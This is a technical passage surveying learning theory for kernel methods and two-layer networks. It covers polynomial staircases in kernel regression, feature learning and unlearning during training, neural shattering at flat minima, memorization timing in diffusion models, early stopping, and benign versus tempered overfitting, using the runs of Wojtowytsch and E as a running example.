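Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, derived the training and test errors when $n$ is a fixed multiple of $d^k/k!$. In the simplest case, where the ridge penalty $\lambda$ is 0 and the kernel has no parts above degree $k$, the test error follows the least-squares formulas that produce double descent, with polynomial coefficients in place of features, so it can peak at each degree $k$.

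Any parts of the kernel above degree $k$ add to the penalty and lower the peak. Hu and Lu illustrate this with a kernel that has no parts above degree 3. Its test error has a sharp peak at the cubic step, a weaker one at the quadratic step and none at the linear step.

Test error can peak even when the labels are exact. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, derived the same kind of formula for inputs on the sphere and for inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. The unlearned high-degree part of the target acts as noise. A peak occurs when this part is large compared with the degree-$k$ part, or when the effective penalty is small.

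### How far the theory reaches

These theorems describe the limit as $d$ goes to infinity, but their predictions also work well at moderate size. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares the predicted test error with simulations of kernel regression in dimension 24, using up to 24,000 points, exact labels and no penalty. The two matched closely, including at several peaks. The peaks were prominent when the kernel's weight fell by a factor of 32 or 128 from one degree to the next. With factors of 2 or 8, they disappeared and the error fell steadily as the sample grew.

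The inputs in Wojtowytsch and E's experiment fill a cube, a case the sharp theorems do not cover. In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) proved a similar barrier for many distributions, including those with independent coordinates in a bounded range. Their bound on the degree is looser. With either sample size in dimension 250, it allows a kernel method to learn polynomials of degree up to 6, while the theorem for the sphere allows only degree 1. In their simulations, the error followed the lower steps, and the pattern was already stable at about 50 dimensions and 2,000 points.

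Donhauser and colleagues also explain that some earlier papers reached a more optimistic conclusion because they assumed that the target's norm in the kernel's function space stays bounded as $d$ grows. For common kernels, even the norm of the function $x_1$ grows without limit. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the assumption does hold, the best possible excess risk shrinks as $n$ and $d$ grow together. The risk still has plateaus, where it stops improving until $n$ passes a threshold.

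In a random feature model, the number of neurons limits learning just as the number of points does. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the smaller of the two determines the step. This suggests another reason why the random feature model learned the single neuron $\sigma(x_1) = x_1/2+|x_1|/2$ so slowly in the side experiment of Wojtowytsch and E. In dimension 250, a quadratic has 31,626 coefficients, more than either the 1,500 neurons or the 10,000 points, so the model should learn only the linear part and a constant. This leaves a mean squared error of about 0.021, an eighth of the error from predicting zero, however long training lasts. In dimension 30, a quadratic has only 496 coefficients, fewer than the neurons or the points, so the model can also learn the quadratic part of $|x_1|$.

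### Features that move during training

The barrier comes from treating all directions alike, which a network can avoid by training its inner weights. Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated the difference with the cubic target $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$ in dimensions 30 and 50. The tangent model did no better than a constant prediction. When they instead pointed each neuron along a coordinate axis, kept these directions fixed and fitted only the outer weights, the error was far below that of the constant prediction. They chose the axes because they knew the target, so the simulation shows that good features exist but not that gradient descent finds them.

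Finding a direction can take few samples. For the single-neuron target, the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training points, which enters the first gradient steps, tends towards the first coordinate axis. With 10,000 points in dimension 250, it is typically 13 degrees from the axis, far closer than any of the network's random starting directions. The random part of the average has a length proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the number of points needed grows in proportion to $d$. A kernel method needs about $d^2/2$ points to learn even the quadratic part of this target. That difference fits the side experiment, in which only the fully trained network learned quickly in high dimension.

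This shortcut works only if the target has a linear part. Without one, the average of $y_i x_i$ tends to zero and gives no direction, as with the cubic target of Ghorbani and colleagues. The network must then rely on weaker, higher-degree signals, which take more data to detect.

General theory is less complete for trained features than for fixed kernels. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks as kernel methods whose features adapt to the target, and proposes a simplified model in which training rotates and rescales the features. The paper presents this model as a way to formulate questions, not as a guarantee for networks. Among the work it reviews, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) train the first layer, use it to define a kernel, and then bound the excess risk of ridge regression with that kernel for a single-neuron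 target. Lecué and colleagues (2025) distinguish learning new features from having fixed features that happen to suit the target, two cases that can both produce a low test error.

Donhauser and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by selecting inputs before fitting a kernel. When the target depended on only a few coordinates, the test error fell as they added the relevant ones, then rose as they added irrelevant ones. They saw the same U shape in housing data with 372 examples and 107 features. The U shape appeared with and without added noise, so noise was not the main cause.

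### What kernel theory predicts for the four runs

Both targets of Wojtowytsch and E are odd, meaning that $f^*(-x)=-f^*(x)$. The cube is symmetric about its centre, so all parts of even degree vanish, including the quadratic part. For a kernel with some weight on every degree, the counts give these predictions:

| $d$ | $n$ | $n$ divided by the count up to degree 2 | $n$ divided by the count up to degree 3 | Parts of the target learned |
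|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20,000 | 40 | 3.7 | Linear and most of the cubic |
| 30 | 4,000 | 8.1 | 0.73 | Linear and some of the cubic |
| 250 | 20,000 | 0.63 | 0.0075 | Linear |
| 250 | 4,000 | 0.13 | 0.0015 | Linear |

The factor $k!$ matters at this size. That run is just below the cubic step if we compare 20,000 with powers of $d$ alone, since 20,000 is about $30^{2.9}$, but well above it if we compare 20,000 with the number of coefficients.

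The kernel defined by the network's starting weights is even more limited. ReLU satisfies $\sigma(z)=z/2+|z|/2$, and Wojtowytsch and E started the constants $b_i$ very close to zero, so each neuron starts as almost exactly a linear function plus an even one. The features that come from small changes in its weights $w_i$ have the same form. Only changes in the $b_i$ contribute nonlinear odd functions, with a weight of roughly $3/d$ relative to the rest. In the kernel regime, this network would therefore learn little of either target beyond the linear part, even with 20,000 points in dimension 30.

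How much this leaves out differs greatly between the targets. The Barron target is almost linear, because

$$|x-a|-|x+a|=\frac{-4\,a\cdot x}{|x-a|+|x+a|}$$

and the denominator varies by only about 4% in dimension 30 and 1.4% in dimension 250. A linear function therefore explains about 99.8% and 99.98% of the variance, respectively. For the coordinate maxima, working out the correlation with each coordinate gives about 68% in dimension 30 but only 28% in dimension 250.

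This explanation depends on the target, unlike the Wasserstein distance and the parameter count. In dimension 250, interpolating the Barron target leaves almost nothing to fit with spikes, while the coordinate maxima leave an unlearned variance of about 0.78. Because the Barron target is nearly linear and the coordinate maxima are strongly nonlinear, the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from that of membership in the Barron class.

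The effect of sample size in the experiment doesn't match the kernel prediction. We can put the tangent kernel of a ReLU network into Hu and Lu's formula, treating the cube as a sphere. For the coordinate maxima in dimension 250, an interpolating predictor then has a population risk of about 0.82 with 4,000 points and 0.95 with 20,000, compared with 1.08 for predicting zero. The risk is higher with more data because 20,000 is closer to the peak at the quadratic step. In the experiment, the population risk rose during training with 4,000 points, and the gap between training and population risk disappeared with 20,000. The missing gap may only mean that the run with 20,000 points stopped long before interpolation. The rise with 4,000 points is harder to reconcile with a kernel method, which should have ended below its starting risk.

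The network behaves differently because its neurons move far during training under the mean-field scaling that Wojtowytsch and E used. Its initial features therefore no longer determine what it can learn.

The coordinate maxima have structure that such a network can detect. The offsets $a_i$ increase from almost $-1$ to 1, so the first coordinates determine most of the maxima. One of the first 32 coordinates attains each maximum about 98% of the time in dimension 250, and one of the first 11 does in dimension 30. Even with 4,000 points in dimension 250, the correlation between the target and the first coordinate is about 14 standard errors above zero.

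If the network concentrated on these coordinates, the relevant count would be much smaller. A polynomial of degree at most 3 has 6,545 coefficients in 32 variables and 364 in 11. Of the four runs, only the one with 4,000 points in 250 dimensions has fewer points than coefficients, and it is also the only one with an appreciable gap. This agreement is suggestive, but it depends on how many coordinates are counted. The first 24 attain each maximum 93% of the time, and a cubic in 24 variables has only 2,925 coefficients, fewer than the 4,000 points. Wojtowytsch and E do not report which coordinates the trained neurons depended on, which would be the direct check.

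## When during training the two risks separate

Kernel theory describes a predictor that already interpolates the training data. A network with mean-field scaling can take a long time to reach interpolation, and its training error and population risk may stay close for most of that time.

### Three stages of training

Montanari and Urbani work out when the two risks separate for inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and labels $y=\varphi(u\cdot x)+\varepsilon$. The label depends on the input only through one direction $u$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\tau^2$. Their network averages $m$ neurons, like the one in Wojtowytsch and E's experiment, but every inner weight vector $w_i$ keeps length 1 and all outer weights $a_i$ start at the same value $a_0$. They let $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow while $\alpha=n/(md)$ stays fixed. The network has about $md$ parameters, so $\alpha$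 is roughly the number of training points per parameter. Their plots use $\alpha=0.3$.

| Training time | Training error | Population risk | Typical outer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Falls slowly | Roughly flat | Between 1 and $\sqrt m$ |
| Order $m$ and later | Falls to zero | Rises | Order $\sqrt m$ |

At first the neurons turn towards $u$, and if the activation suits the target, the training and population risks both approach the noise level. The gap between them stays negligible until the outer weights approach $\sqrt m$. Then the network starts to fit the noise, the component of each $w_i$ along $u$ shrinks to order $1/\sqrt m$, and the population risk climbs to that of a kernel method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this *feature unlearning*.

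The size $\sqrt m$ comes from a bound of Bartlett's. A network whose outer weights have average size $A$ can match $n$ random numbers only to the extent $LA\sqrt{d/n}$, where $L$ depends on the activation. To fit the labels exactly, it has to match noise of size $\tau$, which requires

$$A\ge\frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\frac nd}.$$

With $\alpha$ fixed, the right-hand side is of order $\sqrt m$. The argument that limited weight growth in the slow-training theorem also limits $A$ here. In Montanari and Urbani's unit of time it gives

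$$A(t)\le a_0+\sqrt{\alpha\,\hat R_n(0)\,t}.$$

Combining the two inequalities shows that the network cannot interpolate noisy labels before a time of order $m$.

Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks overfit later. But they hold $\alpha$ fixed, so a network with twice as many neurons is also trained on twice as much data. If time is measured as in Wojtowytsch and E, so that a neuron's speed depends on neither $n$ nor $m$, the same limit is of order $n/d$ and does not depend on the width.

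In the four runs of Wojtowytsch and E, $n/d$ is 16 for 4,000 points and 80 for 20,000 points in dimension 250, and 133 and 667 for the same sample sizes in dimension 30. The inner weights can also grow, which weakens the limit to order $\sqrt{n/d}$, or about 4, 9, 12 and 26. Under either limit, the run with $n/d=16$ could overfit soonest, and it is the one that showed a gap. The stages may hardly separate in that run, and the other three may have stopped before their gaps opened.

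### What is proved

Most of the three-stage picture comes from an approximation. The network's error at a training point is a random function of the weights, because the input and the noise are random. Montanari and Urbani replace these functions with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. They derive equations that are exact for the Gaussian version in the limit, and study them numerically and with expansions for large $m$. Real two-layer networks in dimension 200, trained by stochastic gradient descent, closely followed the predicted curves.

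They prove weaker results without the approximation. For a bounded Lipschitz activation, the gap at time $t$ is at most a constant times $(a_0+a_1t)^2/\sqrt m$, where $a_1$ is also a constant, so it is negligible while $t$ is far below $m^{1/4}$. A network with a smooth activation also follows the equations for the first stage up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. For $m=1{,}500$, these times are about 6 and 2, ignoring constants. Neither result applies to ReLU or shows that overfitting begins at a time of order $m$.

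### Large starting weights

The first stage occurs only if the outer weights start small. If they instead start at $\gamma_0\sqrt m$, as they effectively do under the usual scaling without the factor $1/m$, both errors fall to roughly the level of the best linear fit within a time of order $1/m$. Over times of order 1, the inner weights then move a long way, but at right angles to $u$, so the training error falls while the population risk does not change.

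If $\gamma_0$ is above a threshold, the network interpolates during this phase. Otherwise the outer weights must first grow, which takes time of order $m$ and raises the population risk. Either way, the network never learns the direction $u$, so stopping early cannot recover a good predictor.

A network can lose features without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, find the same loss of alignment in a network trained on each example only once, which has no fixed sample to overfit. This can happen when the quadratic parts of the target and the activation have opposite signs. Neurons that point along $u$ then add curvature of the wrong sign. As the neurons turn away from $u$ and the outer weights grow, the network removes this curvature but keeps the linear part. The loss keeps falling, but only to the level a network reaches without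 learning features. In their theorem, this happens when the outer weights start large enough, and smaller starting values can avoid it.

### Cutting off one point at a time

A model can also fit noise-free labels point by point, and high dimension makes this easier. For two random points in the cube with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, the inner product is a sum of $d$ independent terms with mean 0 and variance 1/9, so its typical size is $\sqrt d/3$. The squared length of each point is about $d/3$. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, as it is for random directions. In dimension 250, most pairs are within 4 degrees of a right angle.

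Now point a neuron at one training point $x_i$. Along that direction, $x_i$ lies at distance $\sqrt{d/3}$ from the centre of the cube, while the other points scatter around zero with standard deviation $1/\sqrt3$. Among 4,000 points, the farthest of the others is typically about 3.6 standard deviations out. If we put the neuron's threshold just beyond it, the neuron is active at $x_i$ and at no other training point, and $x_i$ lies beyond the threshold by

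$$\rho\approx\frac{\sqrt d-3.6}{\sqrt3}.$$

For 20,000 points, the value is 4.0 instead of 3.6. If we write the network as a plain sum, a neuron with an inner weight vector of length 1 needs an outer weight of $1/\rho$ to change the network's output at $x_i$ by 1. Changing the output this way at all $n$ points takes a total weight of $n/\rho$.

| $d$ | $n$ | Distance $\rho$ beyond the threshold | Total weight $n/\rho$ |
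|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3,800 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 24,000 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 7.0 | 570 |
| 250 | 20,000 | 6.8 | 2,900 |

In all four runs, a half-space can separate a typical point from the rest, but correcting every point this way takes by far the least total weight in the run with 4,000 points in dimension 250. Since the total weight grows at most in proportion to time, this run can overfit soonest. The network has only 1,500 neurons, fewer than the number of points, so some neurons have to correct several points. In dimension 250, a neuron aimed at the average of three random points still separates them from the other 3,997, whereas in dimension 30 it usually fails to do so.

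The calculation shows how much one way of fitting requires, and other ways may require less. It also doesn't explain the rise in population risk that Wojtowytsch and E observed. A new input activates each of these neurons with probability only about $1/n$, so they hardly change predictions on new data, and the population risk would stay flat while the training error fell. For the population risk to rise, neurons that are active on many inputs must have changed for the worse.

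### Neural shattering

Gradient descent with a large step size favours *flat* minima, where the loss curves little. For the loss $\lambda\theta^2/2$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so $\theta$ stays bounded only if $\lambda\le2/\eta$. For a network, $\lambda$ becomes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which often rises during training until it hovers around $2/\eta$. Researchers call this the *edge of stability*. Flatness might also protect against overfitting.

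Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that the protection is weak in high dimension. For a two-layer ReLU network with training loss $\mathcal L$ and inputs of length at most $r$, they prove

$$\sum_k|a_k|\,|w_k|\,g_k\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+(r+1)\sqrt{2\mathcal L}.$$

The factor $g_k$ contains the square of the fraction of training points that activate neuron $k$. For a neuron active on one point in 4,000, that square is about $6\times10^{-8}$, so the neuron's weight can be very large without making the minimum sharp. *Neural shattering* is the paper's term for the result, in which neurons have large weights and are each active on a small part of the data.

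For inputs distributed uniformly in a ball, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap of every flat solution is at most of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithms. They also prove that no bound covering all flat solutions can shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. In dimension 250, five times as much data lowers $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ by only 1.3%. For networks with small weights, however, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension.

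The lower bound comes from caps on the surface of the ball.

1. Choose caps of width $\varepsilon$ and depth $\varepsilon^2$ that do not overlap. About $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ of them fit, and each holds a share of about $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ of the data.
2. Give each cap one neuron that is active only there and reaches height 1. Because $g_k$ is tiny near the surface, all these neurons together barely count towards the flatness bound.
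3. Choose the sign of each neuron at random. To learn a sign from noisy labels, one needs roughly one training point in the cap, so $n\varepsilon^{d+1}$ must be about 1.
4. With smaller caps, most signs remain unknown. The caps together hold a share $\varepsilon^2$ of the data, so the error is of order $\varepsilon^2=n^{-2/(d+1)}$.

This proves that bad flat networks exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Liang and colleagues therefore trained networks of width 1,024 on 512 noisy samples for 20,000 epochs with step size 0.5, in dimensions 1 to 6. As the dimension rose, the training loss fell while the error against the noiseless target grew. In dimension 5 they also varied the step size, keeping the product of step size and number of epochs at 10,000. Larger steps left more neurons active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of those neurons grew.

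In another run, with width 2,048, dimension 10 and step size 0.9, each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data. At the training inputs, the squared error against the noiseless target was 1.105. This is close to the noise variance of 1, which means that the network memorized the noise. Its predictions at new inputs could be better or worse. With a penalty on the weights and a step size of 0.01, the error at the training inputs was 0.055. Both the penalty and the step size changed, so this comparison alone does not show which one helped.

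### Data that resist isolation

In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) ask which data a network can split up in this way. They measure this by the *half-space depth* of a point, the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. When the data lie on a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any single point from all the others. For any $n$ distinct points on the unit sphere and labels of size at most $D$, they construct a network with at most $n$ neurons that fits every label. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $1+(D^2+2)/n$, so the minimum is stable for almost any step size below 2. Random points in a 250-dimensional cube are close to this case, since their distances from the centre typically vary by only about 3%.

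If the data instead fill balls in a few $k$-dimensional subspaces, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$, whatever the surrounding dimension. In 50 dimensions with noise variance 1, networks trained on data from a sphere ended with an error of 1.02 against the noiseless target, compared with 0.07 for data from a union of 20 lines. Most neurons were active on less than 10% of the sphere data, while many were active on 10% to 40% of the line data. With 30,000 inputs and the same target function in both cases, a network quickly interpolated Gaussian data but showed little overfitting on images of handwritten digits for tens of thousands of steps.

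Architecture can have a similar effect. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study networks whose neurons each receive only a small patch of the input, as in image models. For patches of $k$ coordinates on a $d$-dimensional sphere, they bound the gap between training and test error by about $n^{-1/6+O(k/d)}$, in a setting where fully connected networks can fit every point. The benefit disappears if a half-space can isolate individual patches. They found that patches in natural images are concentrated enough to make this difficult.

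### Memorization in diffusion models

Training time matters in much larger networks too. A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise step by step, which it learns to do from noisy copies of its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale, 32-by-32-pixel photographs of faces. Their main network had 4 million parameters. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

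Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs, $n$. Memorization began after about $300n$ steps. With 1,024 photographs, none of the generated images were memorized after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps 47.2% were. With 32,768 photographs, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps.

With a larger training set, the network also sees each photograph less often in a given number of steps, which could explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out by training on the full set at every step, with sets of 128 to 512 photographs. Memorization still began at a time proportional to $n$.

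Learning time and memorization time were both inversely proportional to network width. This is consistent with Montanari and Urbani, because Bonnaire and colleagues changed the width without changing $n$. Their analysis of a random feature model points to the same scale as the weight argument above. Each direction in the space of weights has its own learning speed. A few fast directions capture the structure of the whole distribution, and many slow ones capture chance details of the sample. When parameters far outnumber training points, the formula for the slow directions gives a memorization time proportional to $n/d$. With enough data for a given network, memorization never occurs, however long training lasts.

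### When early stopping works

Linear regression shows what stopping early can achieve. Take one direction of the input in which the data have variance $\lambda$, let $\beta$ be the true coefficient, and let $v=\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$ be the variance that label noise gives to the least-squares coefficient. After time $t$, gradient flow from zero has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the least-squares coefficient. The expected squared error of the coefficient is

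$$\beta^2e^{-2\lambda t}+v\,(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2,$$

and it is smallest at $t=\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\beta^2/v)$. If a direction carries no signal, the best time is zero. All directions share one stopping time, so stopping works well when the signal lies in fast directions and the slow ones contain mostly noise. If the signal lies in slow directions, any stop that keeps out the noise also keeps out the signal. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, use a similar separation into modes to calculate the effect of early stopping when the variances follow a power law.

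For a neural network, nobody knows the best time in advance, so it has to be found by measurement. Since the stages can be far apart, it makes sense to measure at logarithmically spaced times, such as steps 100, 200 and 400.

- **Training and validation error.** In the diffusion models, the two losses separated before memorized images appeared, so the losses gave the earlier warning.
- **The mean of $|a_i|\,|w_i|$ over the neurons.** Multiplied by $\sqrt{d/n}$, it indicates roughly how large an accidental pattern the network can fit, for inputs whose coordinates have size about 1. Once this product is comparable to the remaining error, overfitting is possible.
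- **The share of points that activate each neuron**, on training and validation data separately, together with the neuron's weight. A neuron that isolates one training point will be inactive on nearly all validation points.

A neuron being active on only a small share of the training examples is weak evidence of memorization. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes neurons that become active on a coherent subgroup of examples. If the subgroup is real, such a neuron should be active on a similar share of the validation data. Flatness is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs a memorizing network, with one neuron per training point, that is exactly as flat by one measure as a network that has learned the rule, although the memorizing network has larger weights.

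The network to keep is the one with the lowest validation error, even if the gap between training and test error has grown by then. In Montanari and Urbani's account, the best time to stop is the end of the first stage, but the population risk then stays nearly flat for a long time, so stopping somewhat late raises it only slightly. If several checkpoints have validation errors within the error bar of the lowest, the earliest is a reasonable choice because its weights are usually smaller.

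Early stopping can only select among the networks that training passes through, and sometimes none of them is good. It cannot speed up slow learning or supply the data that a kernel method needs for the next step of the polynomial staircase. In the diffusion experiment, with fewer than about 330 photographs, the model starts to memorize before its images reach their best quality. If the population risk rose from the start in Wojtowytsch and E's run with 4,000 points in dimension 250, stopping early would not have helped there either.

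## Fitting noisy labels without harm

Early stopping can keep a model from fitting the noise in its labels, but some models fit all of the noise and still predict almost as well as possible. Their gap between training error and population risk is large anyway. An interpolating model has zero training error, so if the noise has variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{gap}=\sigma^2+\text{excess risk}.$$

The gap is therefore at least $\sigma^2$, however good the predictions are. For example, a predictor can return the stored labels at the $n$ training inputs and match the best possible predictor everywhere else. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a new input almost surely differs from all the training inputs, so the excess risk is zero and the gap is $\sigma^2$.

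*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives a numerical case with 4,096 training examples, one informative feature and 16 irrelevant ones. Noise flips 15% of the labels, so no classifier can have an error rate below 15% on new labels. All five classifiers below have a training error of 0.1%. The first looks up the label of any input it has stored. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature.

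| Classifier | Error on new labels | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up with majority vote | 15.1% | 15.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 15.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 21.4% | 21.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5% | 27.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 28.1% | 28.0 points | 13.1 points |

Measuring error against the noiseless target at the training inputs can mislead in the same way. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025, revised 2026) proves that when training error and excess risk both tend to zero, the root-mean-square error against the noiseless target at those inputs tends to $\sigma$.

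### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to the expected excess risk as $n$ grows.

| Type | Excess risk as $n\to\infty$ | Example in regression |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Tends to zero | The best predictor, changed only at the training inputs |
| Tempered | Tends to a positive, finite value | Nearest neighbour |
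| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | Least squares with as many features as points |

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the noisy label of its nearest training point, so its excess risk tends to $\sigma^2$. The catastrophic example occurs at the peak of double descent. In classification the error rate is bounded, so "catastrophic" means that it tends to the rate of random guessing.

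A network's type of overfitting can change during training. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on inputs from a sphere in five dimensions, with labels equal to 1 plus noise of variance 1. The test error quickly came close to the noise level. Once the training error fell below the noise level, the test error rose and ended above it, at a value that did not grow with $n$.

### How weak directions absorb noise

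In linear regression, a model can fit noisy training labels without the noise spoiling its predictions on new inputs. Suppose each input has one strong feature with variance 1 and $N$ weak features, each with variance $s^2$, all independent. The label is the strong feature plus noise, so the weak features don't help predict it. We take $N$ larger than the sample size $n$ and use the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

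The weak part of an input has an inner product of about $Ns^2$ with itself, but only about $s^2\sqrt N$ with the weak part of another input. The weak features therefore add nearly $Ns^2$ times the identity to the matrix of similarities between training points, just as the high-degree part of a kernel does. The strong feature gets the weight that ridge regression with penalty $Ns^2$ would give it, and the weak features fit the remaining error at each training point. These corrections act like narrow spikes at the training points, so they rarely affect predictions at new points.

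The excess risk has three parts:

- The penalty shrinks the strong weight from 1 to about $n/(n+Ns^2)$, which is harmless if $Ns^2$ is far below $n$.
- Noise also disturbs the strong weight, which adds at most about $\sigma^2/n$.
- The corrections leak slightly into new predictions. Fitting errors of size $\sigma$ at $n$ points takes weak weights whose squares sum to about $n\sigma^2/(Ns^2)$. Each weak feature of a new input has variance $s^2$, so the leakage is about $\sigma^2n/N$.

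Overfitting is therefore benign when

$$Ns^2\ll n\ll N.$$

With $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the three parts come to roughly the following, if the features are Gaussian.

| $N$ | $s^2$ | $Ns^2$ | Error in the strong weight | Leakage | Excess risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.84 |

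The second row has too few weak directions to absorb the noise. In the third, the weak directions have so much total variance that they also absorb the signal.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the condition for general covariance matrices. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, and define

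$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of directions after the first $k$ if those directions have equal variance, and both are smaller otherwise. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Up to constants, the noise then adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big)$$

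to the excess risk. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, overfitting is benign when $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$ all tend to zero. The last of these protects the signal. In the first row of the table, $r_0$ is 11 and $r_1=R_1=10{,}000$, so $k^*=1$ and the noise term is about 0.02. In the third row, $r_0$ is about 1,000, ten times the sample size.

Few covariance matrices satisfy the condition if they stay fixed while $n$ grows. For eigenvalues of the form $k^{-\alpha}(\ln(k+1))^{-\beta}$, Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, where the sum of the eigenvalues barely converges. The condition is much easier to meet if the number of dimensions grows faster than $n$. Adding a little independent noise to every input coordinate can then create the low-variance directions needed, even if the original eigenvalues fall exponentially.

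Kernel regression without a penalty is also minimum-norm linear regression on the kernel's features. Mallinar and colleagues used an approximate formula for its test error, which simulations confirmed, to show that the excess risk tends to $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$ when the $k$th eigenvalue is $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$. For the tangent kernel of a ReLU network on a sphere, $\alpha$ is about $1+1/d$, so the excess risk is about $\sigma^2/d$, or 3% of the noise variance in dimension 30 and 0.4% in dimension 250. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and it overfits catastrophically. These are limits for $n\to\infty$ at fixed $d$. With 20,000 points in 250 dimensions, a kernel method has not reached the quadratic step, so the 0.4% figure does not apply.

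The choice of norm matters too. In some settings, the optimizer Adam favours weights whose largest magnitude is small, rather than weights with a small sum of squares. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that overfitting is benign for this largest-weight norm if $N^2s^2\ll n\ll N$. The first row of the table, with $N^2s^2=100{,}000$, does not meet this condition, but the condition is only sufficient, so overfitting may still be benign there. For the sum of absolute weights, they prove that the excess risk can grow like $\sigma^2\log n$ when every feature takes just two values, $+c$ and $-c$. Earlier work had found benign overfitting for the same norm with Gaussian features.

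### Networks in one dimension and in very many

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks on a task where the correct label is always $+1$, but noise flips each training label to $-1$ with probability $q$. Once a network fits all the noisy training labels, further training with a logistic loss drives it, up to scale, towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights for which the output is at least 1 at every point labelled $+1$ and at most $-1$ at every point labelled $-1$. They measure the share of new inputs that such a network labels $-1$.

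In one dimension, overfitting is tempered. If the network is a local minimum of this problem and $n$ is large, its error is proportional to $q$. This is because when a flipped point lies between two correctly labelled points, the output rises in a straight line from $-1$ at the flipped point to 1 at each neighbour, so the network is wrong on half of each interval. More data makes these intervals shorter but more numerous, and their total length stays the same. For stationary points that are not local minima, Kornowski and colleagues prove only that the error lies between multiples of $q^5$ and $\sqrt q$.

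In high dimension, random points on a sphere are nearly orthogonal, so correcting each flipped point separately takes little additional weight. A network can use its constants $b_i$ to output a positive value everywhere and correct only the flipped points, which takes squared weights that sum to a multiple of $qn$. Without a large positive constant, it would have to fit each of the other $(1-q)n$ points separately, which takes a much larger sum. A network with nearly the smallest possible weights therefore uses a large positive constant. A new input is nearly orthogonal to all the flipped points, so the corrections hardly change the network's output there.

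The theorem for this case requires a small $q$, weights close enough to the smallest possible, and a dimension above roughly $n^2$ times logarithmic factors. For 4,000 points, $n^2$ is 16 million. Even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 250 dimensions would be enough for only about 15 points.

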